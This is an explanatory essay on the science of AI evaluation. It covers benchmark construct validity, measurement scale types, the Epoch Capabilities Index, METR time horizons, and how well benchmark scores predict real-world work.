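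A model's GPQA score is weak evidence that it reasons its way to the answers, and weaker still that it could do a graduate student's job. The score doesn't even establish that the model would do as well if the same questions were reworded. Jo and Wilson had a language model write five new versions of each question and gave them to two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. Both had scored 47% on the original wording, a result that is now well out of date. On a test of movie recommendations, the score on the original wording differed from the average score on the new versions by up to about 8 percentage points, and on GPQA the difference was somewhat larger. Jo and Wilson call this an initial probe, and it cannot show how sensitive today's models are to wording.

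Researchers could strengthen the case that a score measures "reasoning" by changing a premise so that the textbook answer becomes wrong, removing the answer options, or writing new questions after the model's training has ended. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching how people work through a test. If many students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. For language models, evaluators can read the model's written reasoning, although it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

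Another check is whether coaching improves more than the test score. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that if coaching improves both test scores and schoolwork, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. If extra training on GPQA-style questions raised a model's GPQA score without making the model more useful to chemists, the score would be a poor measure of skill in chemistry.

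### How often benchmark designers make the case

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark developers offer evidence of this sort. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out papers that did not fit, which left 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

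| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it wants to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that the benchmark measures this property | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

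The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the property, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Some papers gave no definition, so only about 41% of all the papers gave one that is widely agreed. 61.2% of the papers defined their property as a combination of several abilities, which makes a single score harder to interpret unless the designers also measure the parts.

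Researchers often chose questions for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, all the questions came from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from these questions would not predict how models do with larger numbers.

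Bean and colleagues work through GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, to show better practice. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and noted that a model might fail at arithmetic rather than reasoning. However, they did not analyze the models' errors, and models later did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original ones had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but that its creators' references to "logical reasoning" need more explanation. As with GPQA, the benchmark supports a narrower claim than people usually want to make.

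The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and it counts an obscure benchmark as much as a famous one. A paper that lacks evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but a regulator who picked a benchmark from this literature would often have to produce that evidence independently.

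### Putting a number on construct validity

Psychology does not offer a finished method for quantifying construct validity. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it, so that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to quantify it for tests of language models.

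Researchers can apply the ideas of convergent and discriminant validity by using statistical models to search a large table of scores for clusters of tasks that agree more closely with each other than with the rest. They treat each cluster as a sign of an underlying capability. Kearns did this with the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about dates. The scores came from a public leaderboard that stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

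Kearns compares a new method with two existing ones. Social scientists use latent factor models, which have the form

B = LF + E

where B is the table of scores, F contains each model's hidden capabilities, L says how much each task depends on each capability, and E is the error specific to each task. This method ignores the fact that larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Computer scientists have used "observational scaling laws", which extract capabilities from the scores with principal components analysis and then use them to predict other results. This method has no separate error term, so quirks of individual tasks can end up in the capabilities.

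Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and makes the capabilities depend partly on size:

B′ = LF + E, with F = w log(n) + ε

n is the number of parameters in a language model, w measures how strongly each capability grows with size, and ε is the part of a capability that size does not explain. B′ is the table of scores after a transformation that accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as they rise.

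In the ordinary factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it was related to the size of the language models. Kearns argues that the apparent general intelligence in such results is a stand-in for size. In the new model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, tasks that need some reasoning or a feel for meaning, and tasks that require tracking many steps.

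The case for the new model is weaker than the thesis suggests. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size found nearly the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference to that breakup. The new model did better than this version on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, and slightly worse on measures of fit alone. All three of the new model's main factors were still related to size.

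Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict results on a task that was not used to fit the method. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in their averages came from one task about sequences of events.

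Even a clear win would not fully settle what the construct is. The method groups tasks on which the same models do well, and a researcher then names each group after looking at its tasks. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis cannot show that a capability causes the scores, which is what Borsboom and colleagues require. But it does let researchers test claims that benchmark designers usually leave vague, such as that two tests measure the same skill.

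### Whether every score presupposes a theory

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators cannot avoid theory by just reporting results, because a score is evidence of capability only if someone has already assumed what capability means.

Evaluators usually report the average share of correct answers. Treating this average as the model's capability relies on classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early 20th century. In this theory, an observed score is a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability, and in practice every question counts equally. Item response theory takes difficulty into account, so success on hard questions is stronger evidence of ability.

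Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A test taker who has mastered both will answer correctly unless they slip, and one who lacks either will succeed only by a lucky guess or a shortcut. Bayesian network models add links between skills, so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

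Psychologists designed all of these theories for people, and they treat errors as noise. Jo and Wilson argue that language models' errors are often systematic. They extend the classical theory to

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where φ is the observed score on a question and θ the capability it is meant to reveal. The next three terms are shifts due to the wording of the question (x), the settings of the model (h) and the surrounding context (c), and ε is random error. If the same people wrote all the questions in the same style, the shift from wording may point in the same direction throughout, and more questions in that style would not remove it.

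The authors tested seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, using 20 versions of each question. Average scores on the new versions differed from the original scores by up to 15 percentage points, and whether scores rose or fell depended on the model and the task. On a test of causal judgment, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording, but the larger model scored higher on average across the new versions.

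The choice of theory also mattered. One language model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. In the diagnostic model, a lack of social reasoning was the only possible explanation for the language models' failures at movie recommendation. In the network model, a lack of knowledge about the world could also explain them, so the estimates of social reasoning were much higher.

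This is good evidence that a capability estimate depends on assumptions, but the choice of theory affected conclusions about what the models were good at more than it affected their ranking. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the choice matters less to someone who only wants a ranking. The tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

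Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to fill in an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation the evaluators allowed for, and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. They do not argue that any one theory is correct.

#### Scores for a narrow purpose

Many uses of benchmarks seem to need no theory of this kind. A company that wants software to sort customers' emails by department might collect 500 recent emails, have its staff label them and test two models. If one sorts 94% correctly and the other 86%, the company can choose the first without deciding whether either model "understands language".

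Cronbach and Meehl accepted that someone could use a test to predict sweating without any construct, as long as the correlation held for the people and conditions in question. Jo and Wilson discuss two related views, that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick comparisons and that they serve mainly to predict real-world results. They reply that even these uses involve assumptions about which variation matters, and that stating those assumptions helps when people reuse a score for another purpose.

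That reply is correct, but it does not show that the company needs a theory of capability. The company has to assume that next month's emails will resemble last month's and that the staff labeled them sensibly. It can check both by counting mistakes after a few weeks. These assumptions concern a sample and a scoring rule, not an underlying ability.

A benchmark score alone is not enough to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried. Cronbach and Meehl contrast predicting sweating from a test score with the work of a counselor, who has to forecast how a client will behave in new and perhaps unique situations. No one has measured the relevant correlation, so the counselor must rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. A regulator who asks whether a model could help make a chemical weapon is in the same position. The regulator can't wait for an attack to find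 out whether the benchmark predicted one, and so needs some account of why success on the test questions would carry over to the dangerous task.

### What NIST counts as unanswered

The US government's AI testing center considers most of these problems open. Keller and colleagues give the example of evaluators who claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when their benchmark measures accuracy on math problems. They sort the center's questions into three groups and say the list is incomplete.

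- **Validity:** How can designers establish construct validity, and how can outsiders judge a benchmark from public information? How far do results carry over to other tasks and settings? How much do they depend on the prompt and on overlap with training data? When is it safe to use AI systems as graders, or to rely on a model's reasoning and internal activity as evidence?
- **Interpretation:** How should evaluators express uncertainty, choose human or other baselines, and combine or compare results from different tests? What do they need to report so that others can judge their claims?
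- **Measurement in the field:** How can researchers measure the effects of AI systems and safeguards after release, follow long interactions between people and models, and involve users and subject experts in the assessment?

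## Combining scores into one scale, and testing what it predicts

NIST's open questions include how to combine results from different tests. A regulator with chemistry, programming and reasoning scores for 40 models may want a single number for each model. Averaging the percentages is easiest, but a percentage point on an easy test doesn't represent the same difference in ability as a percentage point on a hard one. The average is also misleading when models took different tests, because a model that took only the easy ones will look better than it is.

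Researchers have built two prominent scales meant to avoid these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon expresses what a model can do as a length of human working time. Before writing either number into a rule, a regulator needs to know which comparisons it supports and how well it predicts other outcomes.

### Which comparisons a scale supports

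Arithmetic on numbers may make no sense for the things the numbers describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much the numbers can change without losing information.

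A nominal scale only labels things. An ordinal scale also puts them in order, and users can change its numbers in any way that keeps that order. For example, squaring every number on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, would lose no information. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, and users can change the unit and move the zero, as they do when they convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero, so users can change only the unit, and it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long or heavy as another. Stevens later added logarithmic interval scales, on which equal ratios represent equal steps, and absolute scales for counts and probabilities, which allow no changes.

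The scale type of an AI measure, such as ordinal or ratio, often depends on what the user takes it to measure. A model that answers 320 of 400 questions correctly has twice as many right answers as one that answers 160. But if the designers add 100 easy questions that both models get right, the scores change from 80% and 40% to 84% and 52%, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6 although neither model has changed. As a measure of capability, a percentage can therefore at best rank models.

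Some leaderboards ask people to choose between two models' answers and turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,500 and 1,400. Differences between ratings are meaningful if the Elo formula fits the votes, but ratios are not.

| Measure | Scale type | Do differences mean anything? | Do ratios? |
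|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rank | Ordinal | No | No |
| Number of right answers, as a count | Absolute | Yes | Yes |
| Percentage score, as a measure of capability | Ordinal at best | No | No |
| Elo rating | Interval, if its formula fits | Yes | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Interval, if its formula fits | Yes | No |
| Time horizon, as a length of human work | Ratio | Yes | Yes |
| Time horizon, as a measure of capability | Logarithmic interval, if difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time | No | Yes, as equal steps |

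### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory allows for differences in difficulty with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the slope of the S-shaped, or logistic, curve. P can stand for the expected score on a whole benchmark as well as for the chance of success on a single question.

Suppose model X took only an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model Y took only a hard one and scored 50%. Going by the percentages, X is ahead. But other models took both benchmarks, and their results place the hard one 2 units above the easy one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, an evaluator can find each model's ability by rearranging the formula:

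θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

For X this gives 0 + ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. For Y it gives 2 + ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is 2. Y is therefore the more capable model. The formula also predicts the scores nobody has observed.

| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X (ability 1) | 73%, observed | 27%, predicted |
| Model Y (ability 2) | 88%, predicted | 50%, observed |

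The evaluator can check the predictions by running the two missing tests. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all four scores the same, because the formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing the slopes by ten would also leave the scores the same. The zero and the unit are conventions, so these abilities form an interval scale at most.

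When all the slopes are equal, the formula is known as the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A comparison between two models then comes out the same on every benchmark. In the example, Y's odds of success are about 2.7 times X's on both the easy and the hard benchmark. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to a textbook on AI measurement, properties like this justify treating total scores as measurements, and versions with separate slopes give them up to fit the data more closely. The book reports that both versions fit AI benchmark results well. They also allow testing with fewer questions. In one study the book cites, 50 questions chosen to suit each model's level led to decisions as accurate as thousands of questions given to every model.

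### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the formula to whole benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its index, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Epoch estimates all three from a large table of scores with many gaps. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The definition looks circular, but enough overlap in the table usually determines both, just as chess federations can rate players who have never met.

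Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. If the formula is right, the 24-point step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is slightly larger than the 20-point step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The scores can't show what percentage more capable one model is than another, because the percentage depends on the values Epoch chose for its two reference models. Fable 5.2's score is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but if Epoch had set the reference models at 30 and 50, the same data would have put Fable 5.2 at 74, which is 48% higher.

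The effect of ten index points on a score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well, but evaluators can learn little from it about models far above or below.

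In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method of estimating the index, to better justify its uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The method produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of a single best one. Epoch reports each model's mean with a 90% credible interval, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. An analyst can also count how often one model ranks above another across the plausible sets, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. The two reference models have no intervals because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

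The revised method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend in the index over time is not an assumption of the method.

Perfect scores are still a problem because the formula never predicts exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. The curve is very flat near the top, so going from 99% to 99.9% on a given benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 91%. The cutoff is likely to matter most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores and are also the ones that regulators care about.

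A single index also hides real differences between models. Kearns found three main factors in older benchmark data, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides Epoch's measure into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In that analysis, models had passed every human group on the scientific axis by summer 2026 but were only reaching the level of skilled generalists on the agentic one. However, four of its ten runs settled on a different solution that placed the human groups slightly differently, so the data do not yet clearly determine which set of axes is best.

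### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by how long people need to do the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method METR used until November 2026. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can on self-contained tasks that software can score. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then try each task, usually six times.

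For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to predict success from the logarithm of the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, α reflects the model's ability and β is how much its log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6 give 2^7, or 128 minutes. The 80% horizon for the same curve is about 26 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, also found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

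The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI.

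#### What the unit adds and what it assumes

Measuring tasks in human time makes the result easy to interpret. A minister knows roughly what a skilled person can do in two hours, but can't tell what a model can do from a score of 150 on an index. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* uses the term "omnibenchmark" for the hope that one such unit could cover roughly any model and any task. Epoch's scale is harder to interpret, but it can include any benchmark without timing people on it.

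Expressing AI ability in human time requires an additional assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people 30 minutes were on average hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

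Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve could predict results it hadn't been fitted to. They fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both of their versions did better than a straight-line method on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction makes less difference to recent models.

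A bigger concern for the newest models is that the straight line may not hold beyond the 30 hours that the tasks covered. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated Rasch abilities, which do not use human time, and the rescaled results almost matched the horizons from the straight-line method. The time-horizon plot may therefore be better evidence about ability on METR's tasks than about the length of human work that models can do.

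Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because it could not get valid timings. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite with 31 long tasks, and people had been timed on only 5 of them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a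 systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the rate of growth stays the same. The rate would change if the factor grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on harder tasks, which might make the factor grow.

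#### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published a revised evaluation on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

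Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and that growth continues on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the original seven-month doubling.

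The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator should therefore take "a working week" to mean a week of checkable technical work. A person's working week usually also includes deciding what is worth doing, and METR's results suggest that models are much weaker at that.

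### Whether a good fit shows a quantity

Both scales fit their data reasonably well, but the Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that a good fit does not show that a property such as capability is a quantity like length. For Michell, a property is a quantity only if its levels have an additive structure, so that one difference between levels can be a definite multiple of another. He argues that psychologists should test for this structure before they try to measure the property. He thinks they usually assume it instead, choose a formula that includes a number for ability, and then cite the good fit as evidence of measurement. But such a formula can produce numbers even if the property's levels can only be ranked.

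People can show that length is additive by laying two rods end to end and finding that the combined rod matches a third. Nobody can join two language models to produce one with the sum of their abilities. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed conjoint measurement, a theory for finding additive structure in how two properties combine to produce an effect.

If success depends on a model's ability plus a question's easiness, the order of success rates across models and questions must follow certain rules. A question that is easier than another for one model must be easier for all of them. A less obvious rule, double cancellation, involves three models and three questions. If X does at least as well on question 2 as Y does on question 1, and Y does at least as well on question 3 as Z does on question 2, then X must do at least as well on question 3 as Z does on question 1. Real data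 can break these rules, so checking them is a direct test of additive structure.

Defenders of the Rasch model reply to Michell that it has exactly this structure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that the rules are easier to test with AI models because evaluators can observe success rates. Unlike a pupil, a language model can attempt the same question 100 times with no memory of its earlier attempts. The chapter's caveats include sampling error and the possibility that success depends on several abilities.

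This reply does not work for the Epoch index, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Of Epoch's two example benchmarks, WeirdML is easier for a model with an index score of 140 (39% against 25% on ARC-AGI), but ARC-AGI is easier for a model at 150 (72% against 59%). The order of the benchmarks by difficulty therefore depends on the model, which violates the simplest rule of additive conjoint measurement.

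Michell has also raised a difficulty for the Rasch model itself, which derives the distances between abilities from the randomness in test takers' answers. If each AI model always solved the questions below its level and never solved those above it, the results would put models and questions in order but would not show how far apart they are. Removing the random error from a test would then destroy the interval scale, which is odd if the scale measures a real quantity. A defender can answer that the chance of success is a stable feature of an AI model and not an error. But AI models are often consistent on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an AI model's attempts at a task had the same result.

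Pragmatists think people can use the scale before the question is answered. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick took this view in their 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* and proposed judging an interval scale by how useful it turns out to be. This is reasonable for many purposes. For example, a regulator that sets a threshold needs only the order of the models, because any change of scale that preserves the order would leave the same models above the threshold.

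Michell's objection has more force against claims about the pace of progress. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 130, 140, 150 and 160. Progress is steady on this scale, but it would appear to accelerate if the upper part of the scale were stretched. Unless equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in capability, we can't tell from the data which description is right. People who say that AI progress is speeding up need to justify the spacing of their scale as well as the order in which it ranks models.

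### Predicting results on new tasks

If usefulness is the standard, prediction is an obvious test, and some researchers consider it the main aim of a science of evaluation. Predictive success would not satisfy Michell, because stretching a scale and adjusting the formula to match leaves the predictions unchanged. But it can show whether a score contains information about anything beyond the tests that produced it.

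A benchmark's average score is little help in predicting performance on a new task, since it does not show what the questions had in common. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) instead infers several abilities at once from the demands of each test item and the pattern of successes and failures. For example, an agent needs both memory and navigation to fetch an object from behind a distant wall. If it fails only when the object is out of sight, memory is the likely problem, and an evaluator can predict trouble on other tasks that depend on memory.

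Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge and had a language model use them to rate the questions in 63 tasks. They then compared these ratings with the results of 15 language models to build a profile of each model's abilities.

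A predictor that used only the demand ratings forecast success on individual questions better than predictors based on the questions' wording or on a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was clearest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. These are much harder to predict than held-out questions from a familiar benchmark, where a predictor can succeed by exploiting quirks of the question set.

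Demand ratings could help predict how a model would perform on tasks that are too dangerous to test. Evaluators could have experts rate how much chemical knowledge and planning a dangerous synthesis requires, then compare the ratings with the model's profile. This would give a regulator an explicit reason to expect that success on harmless questions would carry over to the dangerous task. But the prediction would depend on the quality of the list of demands, and it would be least reliable for a task more demanding than any the model had attempted. If a language model did the rating, someone would also have to check its ratings.

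Later work has used item response theory to predict progress. In research summarized by the Stanford AIMS Lab, estimated ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and estimates of question difficulty carried over between benchmarks.

Forecasting future models is a different test because it depends on the trend continuing. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. The working-week horizon that METR reported in November is close to the forecast's 80th percentile, though METR measured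 it on a different set of tasks. The trend correctly indicated rapid growth but was a poor guide to the exact level within a single year.

### Predicting real work

Employers and regulators mostly want to know what models will do outside tests, and both scales have a weaker record of predicting this. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks built from realistic jobs in digital work other than coding. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that a model could do a whole job. METR found that agents did considerably worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

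In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared the scales with data that OpenAI and Google published about the use of AI in their own work. He projected time horizons for the companies' models from their Epoch index scores. At an 80% success rate, his projections were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

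Gaps of this size are hard to dismiss, but the exact ratios are less meaningful than they seem. Naam converts index scores to horizons, which adds error to that already in the horizons. The 80% level is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or lack essential information, even a perfect model would succeed on only 75% of them, so it would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection, among others. Still, requests with missing information are part of real internal work, and METR's tasks exclude them by design.

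Epoch has tested its own index against its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, six recent models attempted tasks drawn from that work, and graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a warning for evaluators who use models as graders.

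GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch index, but on this work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Under the index formula, two models with equal capability have equal expected scores on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty and slope. The gap must therefore come from chance, from how the graders marked the work, or from abilities that a single number does not capture.

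Chance is a plausible explanation. Before it is fitted to data, Epoch's method assumes that scores on a typical benchmark vary around the formula's prediction with a standard deviation of about 10 points when the expected score is 50%. If the work tasks are about that noisy, two equally capable models would differ by 17 points or more roughly one time in six. The study is therefore weak evidence against the index as a summary of many benchmarks, but stronger evidence that the index is too coarse to choose between two leading models for a particular job. A regulator deciding which models to examine more closely could reasonably treat these two alike, but a company choosing one for research should try both on its own tasks.

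## The argument that standards depend on the science

Governments and companies already attach consequences to scores whose predictive value researchers have only begun to check. *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that evaluations ("evals") need a rigorous science behind them before they can have much real-world impact. Apollo did not think the evaluations of the time would withstand a legal challenge from a company that lost money because of a result.

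Their main evidence was that small choices by the evaluator changed the results. In one study they cited, minor changes to a prompt's format changed some open models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Comparisons between leading models also depended on the method. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with a new way of combining several answers. But when each model answered every question 32 times and the majority answer counted, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, a prompting technique from Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini's record.

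The post describes three stages through which a field of testing passes, with aviation as the model.

| Stage | What the field has | Parallel in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Few agreed practices; researchers explore methods and define basic terms | Early 20th century |
| Maturing | Informal norms, which cannot yet support comprehensive laws | About 1920 to 1950 |
| Mature | Formal standards, statistical confidence estimates and defined consequences for each result | After about 1960 |

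In a mature field, one that is "ready for law", evaluators can state what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether the result would hold under other conditions, and how well results on today's systems predict those on future ones. The paper groups the open research problems under two questions: whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity, and how far anyone can trust the results.

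The history of aviation fits the argument only loosely. The United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than three decades before the period when, according to the post, statistical analysis began to support safety standards. Lawmakers evidently did not wait for the mature stage to regulate flying, although their early rules were less detailed than the later ones.

### The exchange about standards and knowledge

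In the comments under the post, L Rudolf L objected that it focused on the field's structure instead of its content. L Rudolf L argued that a field's standards and its ability to inform policy depend on what its researchers know. On this view, the aim of science is prediction, and the central problem with language models is that researchers can predict so little about them, such as whether a model can do a given task or when a new capability will appear. L Rudolf L thought that researchers could make a lot of progress by steadily adding successful predictions, even if they never managed the ones they most wanted. A reader of the post might instead conclude that the field mainly needed official-looking numbers to show to policymakers.

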